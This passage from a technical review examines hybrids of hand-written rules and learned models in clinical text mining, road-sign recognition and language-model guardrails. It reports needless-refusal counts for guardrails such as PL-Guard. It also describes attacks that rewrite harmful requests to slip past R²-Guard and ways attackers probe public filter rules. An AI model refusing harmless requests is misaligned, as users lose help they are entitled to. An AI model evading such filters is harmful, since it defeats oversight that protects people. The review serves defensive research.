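In their rules-first system, only rules with at least 75% training accuracy could classify cases directly. A support vector machine classified the rest, with the outputs of all the rules among its features. The table gives scores on 120 test summaries, before and after the researchers added information about medical relations, such as whether a treatment improves a problem. Micro F pools all cases, while macro F gives each of the 12 relations equal weight.

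| System | Micro F before | Micro F after | Macro F before | Macro F after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without rules | 56.2 | 56.6 | 51.5 | 53.0 |
| All rules alone | 47.3 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| Accurate rules alone | 24.0 | 26.2 | 39.2 | 39.8 |
| Classifier with rules as features | 57.9 | 57.7 | 53.2 | 54.4 |
| Accurate rules first, then that classifier | 61.1 | 62.9 | 60.7 | 62.5 |

In the full system, using rules as features added 1.1 points of micro F, and applying the accurate ones first added another 5.2. The medical information slightly lowered the micro F of the classifier with rules as features but raised that of the rules-first system by 1.8 points. Evidently, some of the new rules were good, but the classifier made little use of them.

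The accurate rules scored only 26.2 alone because they left most cases unanswered. If they were right 75% to 90% of the time on the test summaries, a score of 26.2 means they covered about a fifth of the cases. By the gain formula, c × (p − a), the classifier must then have been right on only 50% to 60% of the cases the rules covered, even though its features included the rules' answers. The larger improvement in macro F suggests that the rules helped most with rare relations, where the classifier had few examples.

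The gain depended on how finely the task divided the relations. When D'Souza and Ng merged the 12 relations into three and also required the system to identify which events were related, the rules-first system scored 70.2, compared with 69.6 with rules as features and 69.1 without rules.

In both studies, applying the rules in a fixed order worked better than learning weights for them, but neither study tested this on OOD data. D'Souza and Ng's order was also partly fitted to their data, since they used the same summaries to refine the rules, rank them and choose which passed the 75% cut-off. At a hospital with a different writing style, some of those rules might fall well below 75% and still overrule the classifier.

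### What rules add to a stack of models

Before sharing medical records, hospitals have to de-identify them by removing names, dates and other details that could identify a patient. In *Re-examination of Rule-Based Methods in Deidentification of Electronic Health Records*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2020) stacked three de-identification systems and measured the effect of removing each one.

One of the three systems was a rule set that began with hand-written patterns, such as one that treats "Street" or "Avenue" as part of an address. An algorithm then looked for the correction that would fix the most errors on the training records, added it as a new rule and repeated the search 43 times. This raised the F1 from 45.2 to 91.1, so just over half of the final score came from rules fitted to the training records. The other two systems were a neural network and a conditional random field, an older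 kind of model that labels each word based partly on the words around it.

| Systems in the stack | F1 |
|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 96.32 |
| Network and conditional random field | 96.42 |
| Network, conditional random field and hand-written patterns | 96.46 |
| Network and full rule set | 96.66 |
| All three | 96.76 |

This study includes a control that most others leave out, which is adding a second learned model instead of rules. Adding that model to the network gained 0.10 points, while adding the full rule set gained 0.34, even though the rules were much less accurate on their own. One example shows how the rules could help. In "SVR of 1739", the number measures resistance in the blood vessels, but both learned models labelled it as a date. The rules did not, and the combined system used the rules' output.

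The result supports combining different kinds of system, but it is weak evidence for the value of human knowledge, because the hand-written patterns added only 0.04 points to the two learned models. The differences are small, and the test records came from the same collection as the training records. Rules fitted to that collection could lose their advantage on records from other sources.

### Rules tuned to the training notes

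People can also fit hand-written rules too closely to their training notes. Silva, Almeida and Matos (2020), in *Extraction of Family History Information From Clinical Notes*, describe a system that two of them entered in a 2019 contest to find relatives and their diseases in clinical notes. The contest provided 99 notes for training and 117 for testing. The original version of the system used rules adjusted to the training notes and a list of diseases taken from those notes' labels. On the test notes, 85% of what it found was correct, but it found only 62% of what it should have.

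After the contest, the researchers removed the rules they had derived from the training notes and made others more general. They also replaced the disease list with a neural network, so in the resulting hybrid, rules find relatives and the network finds diseases.

The new rules for relatives had an F1 of 0.882 on the training notes and 0.809 on the test notes. The network's F1 for diseases fell by almost the same amount, from 0.869 to 0.791. The rules' training score came from notes the rule writers had already seen, while the network's came from cross-validation, which tests only on notes left out of training. The network's fall therefore suggests that the test notes were harder or labelled differently, which may also explain much of the rules' fall.

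The new system scored 0.508 at linking relatives to diseases and to their state of health, 2.6 points better than the contest version under the same scoring (0.482). The contest version originally scored 0.622, but the researchers later made the scoring stricter. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from removing the overfitted rules, because the researchers added the disease network at the same time.

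Some of the system's rules express relations that hold at every hospital. A father's brother is always a paternal uncle, so a rule that makes this substitution can't go out of date, but it can still receive the wrong input. One note says the patient's father has cancer, then adds that "He has several children" with other women. The system failed to link "he" to the father and recorded the patient's half-siblings as the patient's children.

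### Other kinds of document

Notes from a single institution can differ enough from each other to cause a distribution shift. In *Text mining occupations from the mental health electronic health record*, Chilman, Song and colleagues (2021) wanted to find patients' jobs in the records of a mental health provider in south London. They developed their software on personal history sections, which usually describe a patient's work. They worried that learned components trained on this small set of documents would do badly on other text, such as discharge summaries and risk assessments.

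They therefore built a version with only rules and a hybrid version. In the hybrid, one learned model helps find mentions of jobs and another helps decide whose jobs they are, since notes also mention the jobs of parents and partners. Two researchers checked both versions on 100 personal history documents and 100 documents of other types. Both versions had a precision of at least 79%, and the researchers chose the hybrid because it was better at deciding whose job it was.

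This is mild evidence that learned components can keep working when the document type changes, contrary to what the researchers had feared. The test covered only documents in which the software had found a job, so it did not measure how many jobs each version missed. With 100 documents of each type, a difference of a few points could be due to chance. All the documents came from one provider, and Chilman and colleagues say the software needs validation before anyone uses it elsewhere.

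The software often mistook the job of a nurse or psychiatrist mentioned in a note for the patient's own, so the team later added a hand-written rule that stopped it from assigning any health or social care job to a patient. This removed a common error, but the software can no longer recognise when a patient is a nurse. The finished software had a precision of 79% and found 77% of the jobs in a separate set of personal history documents.

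*The Genia Event and Protein Coreference tasks of the BioNLP Shared Task* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) reports a larger comparison between document types. Fifteen teams competed to extract biological events, such as one protein binding to another, from biomedical research papers. The teams had 800 abstracts for training but only five full papers. The table compares the F-scores of six systems on 260 test abstracts and four full papers.

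| System | Type | Abstracts | Full papers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUST | learned | 57.5 | 52.7 | −4.8 |
| UMass | learned | 56.1 | 53.1 | −2.9 |
| UTurku | learned | 54.4 | 50.7 | −3.7 |
| MSR-NLP | learned, with some rules | 52.2 | 49.8 | −2.4 |
| ConcordU | rules | 50.3 | 50.4 | +0.1 |
| TM-SCS | rules | 39.1 | 36.1 | −3.0 |

ConcordU's rules lost no accuracy on full papers, and the organisers suggest this is because people generally fit rules less aggressively to the training data. But TM-SCS also used rules, and it lost about as much as UMass. FAUST and UMass lost more than ConcordU but still scored higher on full papers. ConcordU therefore resembles the "rules alone" row in the earlier invented example, which loses little on new data but scores below the best models on both kinds of data.

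The organisers also note that both rule-based systems did best on simple events in methods sections, which differ most from abstracts. ConcordU found 72% of these events and FAUST 48%. However, these percentages are consistent with only 25 such events, of which ConcordU would have found 18 and FAUST 12.

### Pneumonia notes in two health systems

Testing rules at another institution gives stronger evidence of robustness than testing them on other documents from the same one. In *Development and evaluation of an interoperable natural language processing system*, Chapman, Peterson and colleagues (2022) wrote 782 rules to decide whether a note diagnoses pneumonia. They developed the rules on 800 notes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), then applied them to notes from the University of Utah, which uses different records software.

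The rules first find terms such as "pneumonia", then look nearby for words that negate the diagnosis, make it uncertain or place it in the past. Other rules recognise section headings, because "pneumonia" means something different under "Past Medical History" than under "Assessment". A final step turns the findings into a yes or no.

The researchers wrote partly separate rules for emergency notes, radiology reports and discharge summaries. In an emergency note, "rule out pneumonia" means the doctor thinks pneumonia is possible, while in a radiology report it only gives the reason for the scan. A single rule for this phrase would be wrong in one of the two document types, and someone who knows how doctors write can prevent the error without training data.

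They also fine-tuned BERT on the VA notes for comparison. The table gives F1 scores on 100 test notes of each type at each institution. It also gives the number of notes the rules wrongly flagged as pneumonia, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Notes | BERT, VA | Rules, VA | Rules, Utah | Wrongly flagged, VA | Wrongly flagged, Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 60.3 | 87.1 | 89.3 | 5 of 57 | 9 of 47 |
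| Radiology | 67.9 | 82.0 | 87.9 | 10 of 74 | 12 of 53 |
| Discharge | 81.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 | 7 of 43 | 20 of 59 |

Chapman and colleagues conclude that the rules kept their performance on emergency and radiology notes and lost it only on discharge summaries. The F1 scores support this, but across all three note types, the rules wrongly flagged 26% of the notes without pneumonia in Utah, compared with 13% at the VA. F1 only partly reflects this increase because of label shift, since more of the Utah emergency and radiology notes were positive. The rules missed fewer cases in Utah, 6 of 141 compared with 11 of 126, but overall accuracy fell from 89.0% to 84.3%.

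Most of the extra errors were in discharge summaries. In Utah, the section on a patient's stay typically included more background, such as diagnoses doctors had considered and rejected. The rules often misidentified these as the final diagnosis. They also failed to recognise some Utah headings.

The researchers then read some notes from a separate set of 267 Utah notes and added 34 rules, mostly for section headings. On the test notes, this cut errors from 47 to 31 without introducing new ones. Accuracy rose to 89.7%, about the same as at the VA. The F1 for discharge summaries rose only to 83.4, still below the VA score, because a new heading rule doesn't distinguish a rejected diagnosis from a final one.

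This is good evidence that people can adapt rules with little work. It doesn't show that rules adapt better than models, because the researchers never tested BERT in Utah, before or after training it on the 267 notes. BERT was also a weak baseline at the VA. It could process only 512 word pieces at a time, so the researchers had to cut long notes, and they had no graphics processors for further training on VA text. They do point out that hospitals can share rules freely, while a model trained on patients' notes may raise privacy concerns.

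The study also did not test a hybrid of rules and a learned model. If a better model had been 90% accurate in Utah, putting the original rules first would have lowered accuracy, because the rules label every note and would have left none for the model.

### Removing names from records sight unseen

*A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes* (2019) observes that most de-identification research uses training and test notes from a single institution. A 2016 contest offered a more realistic test in its "sight unseen" track, where teams had to run existing systems on 600 psychiatric notes without any labelled examples of such notes. Earlier contests had used other kinds of record, such as discharge summaries.

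The second-place entry, described in *A hybrid approach to automatic de-identification of psychiatric notes* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2017), was mostly learned. It used a conditional random field trained on records from a 2014 contest, then applied rules to correct the model's common errors. Its rank shows that a learned system with a few rules could be competitive on an unfamiliar type of note, but not how much accuracy the system lost on the new notes or whether the rules helped.

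Rule writers could hardly have foreseen some features of the notes. For example, faulty software had joined some words, as in "winterHx", where "winter" counts as a date and "Hx" means history. A rule that looks for "winter" as a separate word would miss it. After seeing the notes, the team wrote a rule that splits a word wherever a capital letter follows a lowercase one.

In the contest's other track, teams received labels for those 600 notes and tested their systems on 400 more. Lee and colleagues gave rules a much larger role in this track. Their patterns covered details with a regular form, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and types of detail too rare for a model to learn. Where a rule and a learned model labelled overlapping text, the system kept the rule's label. This system also came second, with an F1 of 90.7.

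Another 244 hand-written patterns match entries such as "cocaine: no", which never contain personal details, so that the system can exclude them. These patterns may have improved the score, but they depend on the layout of one set of notes and would probably be useless for notes with a different layout.

The team also kept the 2014 records as training data, using a method that separates general cues from local ones. It makes three copies of each list of features x, one shared by both collections and one for each collection alone. The copy for the other collection is filled with zeros:

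```
record from 2014:  (x, x, 0)
record from 2016:  (x, 0, x)
```

Training tends to put weight on the shared copy of a cue that works in both collections, and on a collection's own copy of a cue that works only there. "Dr" before a name might work in both, while a particular heading might work in only one. An expert writing rules for a new hospital also judges which cues are general and which are local, but the algorithm needs labelled data from both sources to separate them.

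Rerunning the sight-unseen test without the rules, or with current models, would be useful. That is now difficult because the 2016 notes have been withdrawn over privacy concerns, as *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification* (2024) reports.

### Rules with newer language models

Most of these comparisons used models that are weak by current standards. *Identifying Asthma-Related Symptoms From Electronic Health Records* (2025) compared rules, a BERT model and a hybrid of the two on 1,600 notes from a large US health system. The table gives F1 scores for deciding whether a note reports each symptom.

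| Symptom | Rules | BERT | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.972 | 0.927 | 0.974 |
| Wheezing | 0.964 | 0.941 | 0.968 |
| Chest tightness | 0.966 | 0.952 | 0.967 |

The hybrid's F1 was 0.014 to 0.047 higher than BERT's, but for three of the four symptoms it was almost no better than the rules, with a gain of at most 0.004. People describe a symptom such as wheezing in only a few ways, which probably made it easy to write good rules. For coughs, the rules and BERT had the same F1 and the hybrid improved on both, so the rules and BERT must have made some different mistakes.

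Large language models have since matched or exceeded hand-written rules on at least one task of this kind, extracting findings from reports of CT scans for pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung). *Who labels best?* (2026) found this for both freely available and commercial models, but a hybrid that applied the rules first performed best.

The researchers apparently built their answer key by correcting the rules' own output. This could favour the hybrid, because any rule error they missed would count as a correct answer. They audited a random sample of 400 fields where they had initially accepted the rules' answer and found no hidden errors. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.75%, so the bias is probably small. If the rules are that precise, putting them first is also safe on similar reports, since even a perfect language model would be less than one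 percentage point more accurate on those fields.

Neither study shows whether these hybrids would work at another institution. All the CT reports came from one hospital network and followed a single template. This is close to ideal for hand-written rules because each finding has a fixed place and a limited vocabulary. With a different template, the rules might still match but extract text from the wrong field, and the hybrid would then use their output without running the language model.

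## Rules as a check on attacked and harmful inputs

Attacked inputs are OOD data because they differ systematically from the training data. Some shifts are accidental, as when a hospital changes its report template and breaks an extraction rule. An attacker deliberately changes an input to make a classifier mislabel it, often after studying the system, and may design the change to defeat the rules as well.

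Average scores predict performance under attack poorly. Suppose 97% of the emails that match a rule for legitimate invoices are legitimate. A spammer can copy the wording of the other 3% and send it a million times, and the rule's precision on those messages is zero. In the gain formula, c × (p − a), an attacker can lower any of the three terms. Attacking only the model lowers a, which makes the rules more valuable. Avoiding the rules' conditions lowers c, and imitating them lowers p. Rules therefore help most when their conditions are harder to fake than the cues the model relies on.

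### Checking a road sign against its shape

Stickers on a stop sign can make a neural network misread it, but the sign still has eight sides. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, used this idea to protect a classifier for German road signs. They added 18 detectors for shapes, colours and symbols, and linked them to the classifier's label with two kinds of rule:

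- A permissive rule infers the sign from a feature. If the sign is an octagon, it is a stop sign.
- A preventative rule infers a feature from the sign. If it is a stop sign, it is an octagon.

They covered 12 of the collection's 43 types of sign and wrote one rule of each kind for each of the 12. Six of these types have a border that no other type shares. The other six, which include speed limits, needed permissive rules about their contents, such as the digits "50".

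The rules are hand-written, but the detectors are neural networks. To keep the detectors from repeating the main model's mistakes, a conventional image-processing program first extracts the sign's border or the outline of its symbols and discards the rest of the picture. This removes any sticker in the middle of the sign before the image reaches the octagon detector.

The combiner is a weighted sum. Let m be 1 if the main model sees a stop sign and 0 otherwise. Let s_i and s_j be the outputs of the detectors used in permissive and preventative rules. Then:

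log-odds of a stop sign = b + w(2m − 1) + Σ u_i s_i − Σ v_j (1 − s_j)

A permissive rule can only raise the log-odds, and a preventative rule can only lower them. In an invented example, b is 0, the main model has a weight of 2, and one octagon detector feeds both rules, which each have a weight of 3. If stickers make the main model miss a stop sign but the detector still finds an octagon, the sum is −2 + 3 = 1, or a 73% probability of a stop sign. If the main model mistakes a speed limit sign for a stop sign and the detector finds no octagon, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, or 27%. But if the stickers make the detector miss the octagon too, the sum is −2 − 3 = −5, or 0.7%, compared with 12% from the main model alone, so the rules have made the system more confident in the wrong answer.

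The main model was almost perfect on ordinary images, so training gave it a dominant weight and the rules had no effect. Gürel and colleagues fixed this by randomly flipping the main model's output in some training examples, which forced the combiner to rely on the detectors as well. The share of flipped examples is in effect a guess about how common attacks will be. They tried 11 shares and report the best results, which came from a share of 0.8 in some tests and 0.2 in others. The individual scores are therefore somewhat optimistic, though they also report consistent gains with the share fixed at 0.5.

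### What the theorem requires

Gürel and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the hybrid is more accurate than its main model on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. The theorem covers decisions with two possible labels. In a simplified version, there are n permissive and n preventative detectors, all equally good. Let t be the chance that a detector gives its evidence when it should, and e the chance that it does so when it shouldn't. For an octagon detector in a permissive rule, t is how often it fires on stop signs and e is how often it fires on other signs. Let A be the main model's accuracy on one kind of input, ordinary or attacked, and M its accuracy on the mixture. The hybrid is more accurate if, for both kinds of input,

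(A − 1/2 + n(t − e)) / (n + 1) > √( (4 / (n + 1)) × ln(1 / (1 − M)) )

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the main model is right on all ordinary inputs and 5% of attacked ones, and half the inputs are attacked, so M is 52.5%. With t = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when n is at least 7, which means 14 detectors for a single sign. With one detector of each kind, as in the road-sign experiment, even perfect detectors would meet the condition only if M were below 4%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the hybrid can still improve on the main model without meeting it. However, the theorem does not explain the experimental results.

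The proof also assumes that, for a given sign and a given kind of input, the models make their mistakes independently. But the road-sign detectors depend on the same program to cut out part of the image. A single change that causes an error in this program could make many of them fail together, so an attacker has a reason to look for one.

### Results with and without an attack

The table gives accuracy in per cent for two main models, with and without the rules. One is an ordinary network, and the other had attack training, meaning its training images included attacked ones. The attacks change each pixel's brightness by at most the stated amount, on a scale from 0 to 255.

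| Test images | Ordinary network | With rules | Attack-trained network | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.4 | 98.3 | 93.7 | 96.8 |
| Attacked, up to 4 | 67.3 | 85.4 | 84.2 | 92.1 |
| Attacked, up to 8 | 43.1 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 81.6 |
| Attacked, up to 32 | 3.6 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 30.6 |
| Low contrast | 57.6 | 72.4 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| Fog | 76.2 | 78.1 | 59.1 | 67.4 |

Adding the rules lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on unchanged images by 1.1 percentage points, or about 43 of the 3,888 test images. It raised accuracy by 28.7 points when the attack changed pixel values by up to 8. The researchers also digitally added stickers to 40 photographs of stop signs. The ordinary network recognised two of the signs, and the hybrid recognised 35.

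Fog and low contrast are natural shifts rather than attacks. The rules helped there too, by 14.8 points for low contrast but only 1.9 for fog. The gain for fog may be smaller because fog also blurs the edges that the detectors need.

The attacks in the table target only the main model, so the results mostly show that the detectors have different weaknesses. Gürel and colleagues could not attack the whole hybrid directly because some parts of it don't provide the gradients that such attacks use, so they trained a network to imitate its labels and attacked that copy. With changes of up to 8, the rules still added 15.7 points of accuracy to the ordinary network, but only 2.3 to the attack-trained one. With changes of up to 32, the rules slightly reduced the accuracy of two networks that had stronger attack training.

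An attack designed for this hybrid might do more damage. Gürel and colleagues note that many earlier defences failed once attackers adapted to them. Gürel and colleagues did not test a control that combined several networks without rules.

*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020) derives robustness certificates for detectors joined by logical rules. Each certificate is a mathematical proof that no change below a given size can alter the output, so it covers even unknown attacks, but only up to that size. On photographs of primates, the certified robustness exceeded 50% even when small attacks hit half of the detectors. Exact reasoning over many weighted rules takes too much computation, so *CARE* (2022) approximates it with another neural network. This makes larger rule sets practical but puts a learned part back into the combiner.

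### Rules between categories of harm

A guardrail is a separate filter that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. Many score several categories of harm and treat each score separately. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) links the scores with rules. A direct rule connects a category to the final label, so that "self-harm" implies "unsafe", for example. An indirect rule connects two categories, so that "instructions for self-harm" implies "self-harm".

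The system scores every combination of true and false values for the categories and the final label. The score is the combination's probability according to the learned filters, multiplied by e to the power of the summed weights of the rules the combination satisfies. The probability that a text is unsafe is the total score of the combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the total score of all combinations.

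In this invented example, the filters give "self-harm" a score of 0.6 and "unsafe" a score of 0.4, and the rule from self-harm to unsafe has a weight of 2.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Probability from filters | Rule satisfied | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.24 | yes | 1.77 |
| true | false | 0.36 | no | 0.36 |
| false | true | 0.16 | yes | 1.18 |
| false | false | 0.24 | yes | 1.77 |

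The two unsafe combinations account for 2.96 of the total weight of 5.09, so the rule raises the probability from 40% to 58%. A direct rule with a positive weight never lowers this probability. It leaves the probability unchanged when the category score is 0 and raises it most when the score is 1.

The number of combinations doubles with every added category, so Kang and Li also divide the categories into loosely related groups and reason about one group at a time. This cut reasoning time from 0.112 to 0.006 seconds per text, with the same average accuracy.

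The rules' weights can be fitted to simulated cases instead of real examples. In one version, Kang and Li generated random category scores, discarded those that broke an indirect rule, labelled a case unsafe if any score exceeded 0.5, and fitted the weights to the remaining cases. A combiner fitted this way can't overfit to a collection of real texts. On both collections they tried, it did about as well as one fitted to real training data.

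### What the rules added, and what the attack test leaves out

R²-Guard takes its scores from three existing learned filters. The table compares it with the best of the three and with a control that takes the highest of the same scores without using rules. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a filter's precision over all cut-offs and is 1 for a perfect filter.

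| Benchmark | Best single filter | Highest score, no rules | R²-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mod | 0.870 | 0.876 | 0.926 |
| ToxicChat | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| XSTest | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.878 |
| Overkill | 0.855 | 0.879 | 0.921 |
| BeaverTails | 0.789 | 0.797 | 0.830 |
| TwinSafety | 0.737 | 0.653 | 0.758 |

R²-Guard performs best on all six benchmarks, but it beats the best single filter by only about 0.02 on ToxicChat and TwinSafety. The control is valuable because it uses the same learned filters, but it combines them crudely, by taking the highest score. On TwinSafety, which Kang and Li designed to be difficult, the control does much worse than one of the filters alone. The rules let several moderate scores add up, but a weighted average could do that without any logic, so comparing R²-Guard with a weighted average would better test whether the rules matter.

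Kang and Li also tested attacks that disguise harmful requests. R²-Guard flagged every request in the original set, while the control flagged 88%. Against one attack computed on a copy trained to imitate R²-Guard, R²-Guard flagged 97% and the control flagged 66%. Attacks that use a language model to rewrite the request were more effective. Against two of these, R²-Guard flagged 58% and 38%, compared with 56% and 28% for the control. Kang and Li point out that some rewritten requests had become less harmful, so failing to flag them was not always an error.

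All the requests in this test were harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The direct rules can only raise the probability that a text is unsafe, and Kang and Li kept the cut-off at 0.5 for every filter. Some of R²-Guard's advantage may therefore come from flagging more texts in general. The six benchmarks include harmless texts, but their scores measure how well a filter ranks texts, not how many false alarms it gives at 0.5.

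R²-Guard's rules also did not recognise "unseen" harm categories by themselves. Kang and Li added hate, sexual content, harassment and violence one at a time, each with rules and a learned filter for that category. R²-Guard handled each category well once it was added, and the other filters did not need retraining, which is useful.

### Later guardrails

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the category filters with questions to a language model. For each request and draft answer, the model estimates the probability that statements such as "the request is harmful" or "the answer is a refusal" are true. Hand-checked rules then compute the risk that the answer gives harmful help and the risk that it needlessly refuses. If either risk exceeds 50%, the model writes a new answer, with the risk of harm taking priority.

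PL-Guard was tested on XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that may look harmful. Another language model judged the final answers.

| Method | Harmful help, of 200 | Needless refusals, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 44 | 5 |
| Safety policy added to the prompt | 0 | 83 |
| Language model as judge | 12 | 13 |
| PL-Guard | 1 | 36 |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers than the judge did and caused 23 more needless refusals. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if harmful answers are the more serious error, as Chatterji and colleagues believe. But they compare the methods at only one setting each, and a stricter judge might have reached the same balance without rules.

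More detailed rules helped PL-Guard up to a point. With 4 statements to check, it gave harmful help 4 times and refused needlessly 41 times. With 16 statements, it gave harmful help once and refused needlessly 36 times, and 24 statements brought no further improvement. This comparison used the same requests as the main result, so the version with 16 statements may look slightly better than it is.

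*GuardAD* (2026) also uses rule checks to protect models that drive cars. One of its rules requires the car to slow down or stop if a cyclist is approaching from the front. The paper criticises earlier safeguards for applying fixed rules to a single moment, and its own safeguard also tracks how the situation has developed. An attack that hides the cyclist from the detector would still prevent the rule from triggering.

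Combining defences can also improve results on OOD data without any hand-written rules. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose among three learned defences, using 31 features such as text length and the models' uncertainty. The combination beat each single defence on two technical datasets from outside the training domains.

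### One word list on three hate-speech collections

Many online platforms use lists of banned words and phrases to find hate speech. *Rule By Example* (Clarke, Hall and colleagues, 2023) applied one list of 2,957 entries to three collections: HateXplain (social media posts), Jigsaw (Wikipedia comments) and CAD (Reddit entries). The table gives the list's results, with the second and fourth columns calculated from the published figures.

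| Collection | Hateful texts | Hateful texts flagged | Other texts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 59% | 69% | 32% | 76% | 0.719 |
| Jigsaw | 1% | 36% | 2% | 16% | 0.226 |
| CAD | 10% | 19% | 1.5% | 59% | 0.290 |

The list found 69% of the hateful texts in one collection but only 19% in another, which suggests that people expressed hate differently in the two. Its low precision on Jigsaw results from label shift, since the list flagged a much smaller share of harmless texts there than in HateXplain.

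Even the F1 of 0.719 on HateXplain is lower than the 0.745 that flagging every post would score. Rules taken from a dataset's own annotations were not reliably better. Clarke and colleagues used a program to extract 2,712 phrases that CAD's annotators had marked as reasons for their labels. Matching these phrases found 84% of the hateful entries, but with a precision of only 11%.

The hybrid, Rule By Example, uses the word list more cautiously. Each rule has a stored example of a text it correctly flags. When rules fire on a new text, one neural network encodes their examples and another encodes the text. The system labels the text hateful if the two encodings are similar. Training moves the encodings apart when a rule fires on a harmless text, so the system can learn where a rule is too broad. If no rule fires, the system compares the text with randomly chosen examples.

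With MPNet, a pretrained language model, this raised F1 from 0.823 to 0.837 on HateXplain, from 0.581 to 0.604 on Jigsaw and from 0.463 to 0.476 on CAD. These gains are small. The hybrid also uses two networks where the ordinary classifier uses one, so a second network without rules would have been a useful control.

Clarke and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same collection, so these gains don't show whether the models transfer to other collections. Only the word list was the same in all three tests, and it performed poorly. A hybrid trained on HateXplain and tested on CAD would start with rules that fire on less than a fifth of the hateful entries, and would depend on its neural networks and random examples for the rest.

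### Flagging an input instead of labelling it

Rules can also flag unfamiliar inputs so that a person can check them or the system can stop. This is easier than labelling the inputs, because a rule can show that something is wrong without identifying the right label.

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, use three neural networks to identify a road sign's type, colour and shape. These outputs can form 1,720 combinations, but German traffic regulations allow only 43, one for each type of sign. The system flags an image as out-of-distribution if the combination is not allowed, such as a blue stop sign. If the combination is allowed, the system flags the image only when the networks' average confidence is low.

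Networks guessing at random on an unfamiliar image would produce an allowed combination only 2.5% of the time, but real networks don't err independently, because the same image can push all three towards one familiar sign. Kirchheim and colleagues trained a separate network for each property because they suspected that a shared one would make such errors more common.

They tested the system on pictures of textures, scenes and other unrelated subjects. Over ten rounds of training, it detected these pictures significantly better than the same three networks without rules, so this test has a control that Gürel and colleagues' test lacks. But unrelated pictures are easy for rules about road signs to detect. Attacked or foreign signs with familiar colours and shapes would be a harder test.

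The same method did less well on photographs of primates, where the rules came from WordNet and included facts such as "every gibbon is an ape" and "no ape is a monkey". These rules allow only 16 of 2,048 combinations, an even smaller share than for road signs, yet other methods often performed better. The rules also rejected some ordinary primate photographs. The species network had misclassified 46.8% of these, compared with 18.6% of all primate photographs, so many of the rejections were useful warnings about a wrong label, while the rest were false alarms.

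Adding more detectors makes false alarms more likely. If each detector is right on 99% of familiar images and their errors are independent, three detectors are all right on 97% of those images and eight on 92%. A new rule can only add rejections, so a growing rule set tends to make the system less usable rather than less safe. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) reduces this problem by giving each rule a weight, so that an input that breaks one rule becomes more suspect but is not automatically rejected. Kirchheim and Ortmeier report that adding such rules significantly improved many existing detectors, and they describe a way to learn the rules from data.

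### Counting how often rules fire

*Rule-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (De Bernardi, Narteni and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that checks whole batches of data for shifts. An algorithm learns a set of rules from the training data. The system then divides those data into batches and records how often each rule fires in each batch. Differences between the training batches show how much variation is normal. If a new batch differs from most training batches by more than that, the system raises an alarm.

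Suppose three rules fire on 30%, 20% and 10% of a typical training batch, and the differences in these rates between any two training batches add up to at most 6 points. In a new batch, the rules fire on 15%, 20% and 25%. The differences from the typical batch add up to 15 + 0 + 15 = 30 points, which is more than 6, so the system raises an alarm. De Bernardi and colleagues use this sum along with other measures, and an alarm from any one of them is enough.

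This needs no labels for the new data, and the same counts are available for hand-written rules. Those counts would have exposed SpamAssassin's faulty date rule within hours.

However, the counts can't reveal a change in the right labels if the inputs stay the same, or a single attacked input in an otherwise normal batch. An attacker who sends a few messages a day probably wouldn't change the counts enough to trigger an alarm, but one who sends a million might.

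### Rules an attacker can read

A spammer can download SpamAssassin, run a draft message through its public tests, and reword it until few of them fire. A list of banned words has the same weakness, because anyone who reads it can see which spellings to avoid. Keeping the rules secret helps for a while, but an attacker can still learn about them by sending inputs and watching which ones get through. Explaining each rejection speeds this up, although clear explanations are one of the main reasons for using rules.

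Knowing a rule helps an attacker less if the rule's condition is hard to change. The rule that instructions for self-harm count as self-harm content is true by definition, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it and has to fool the learned filters that supply its inputs. The octagon rule gives only partial protection. It holds up against stickers in the middle of a stop sign, but an attacker who knows the rule could put them on the edge.

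Rules also can't stop a kind of harm that nobody has written a rule about. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026), which checks images against explicit safety rules, acknowledges that the method's coverage depends on how complete those rules are, and that real safety decisions often draw on precedents and expert judgement, which its logic can't use. The paper's case for rules is that changing one takes less work than collecting new training data and retraining a model. This helps against attackers who keep adapting, provided someone watches for new attacks and has the authority to change the rules.
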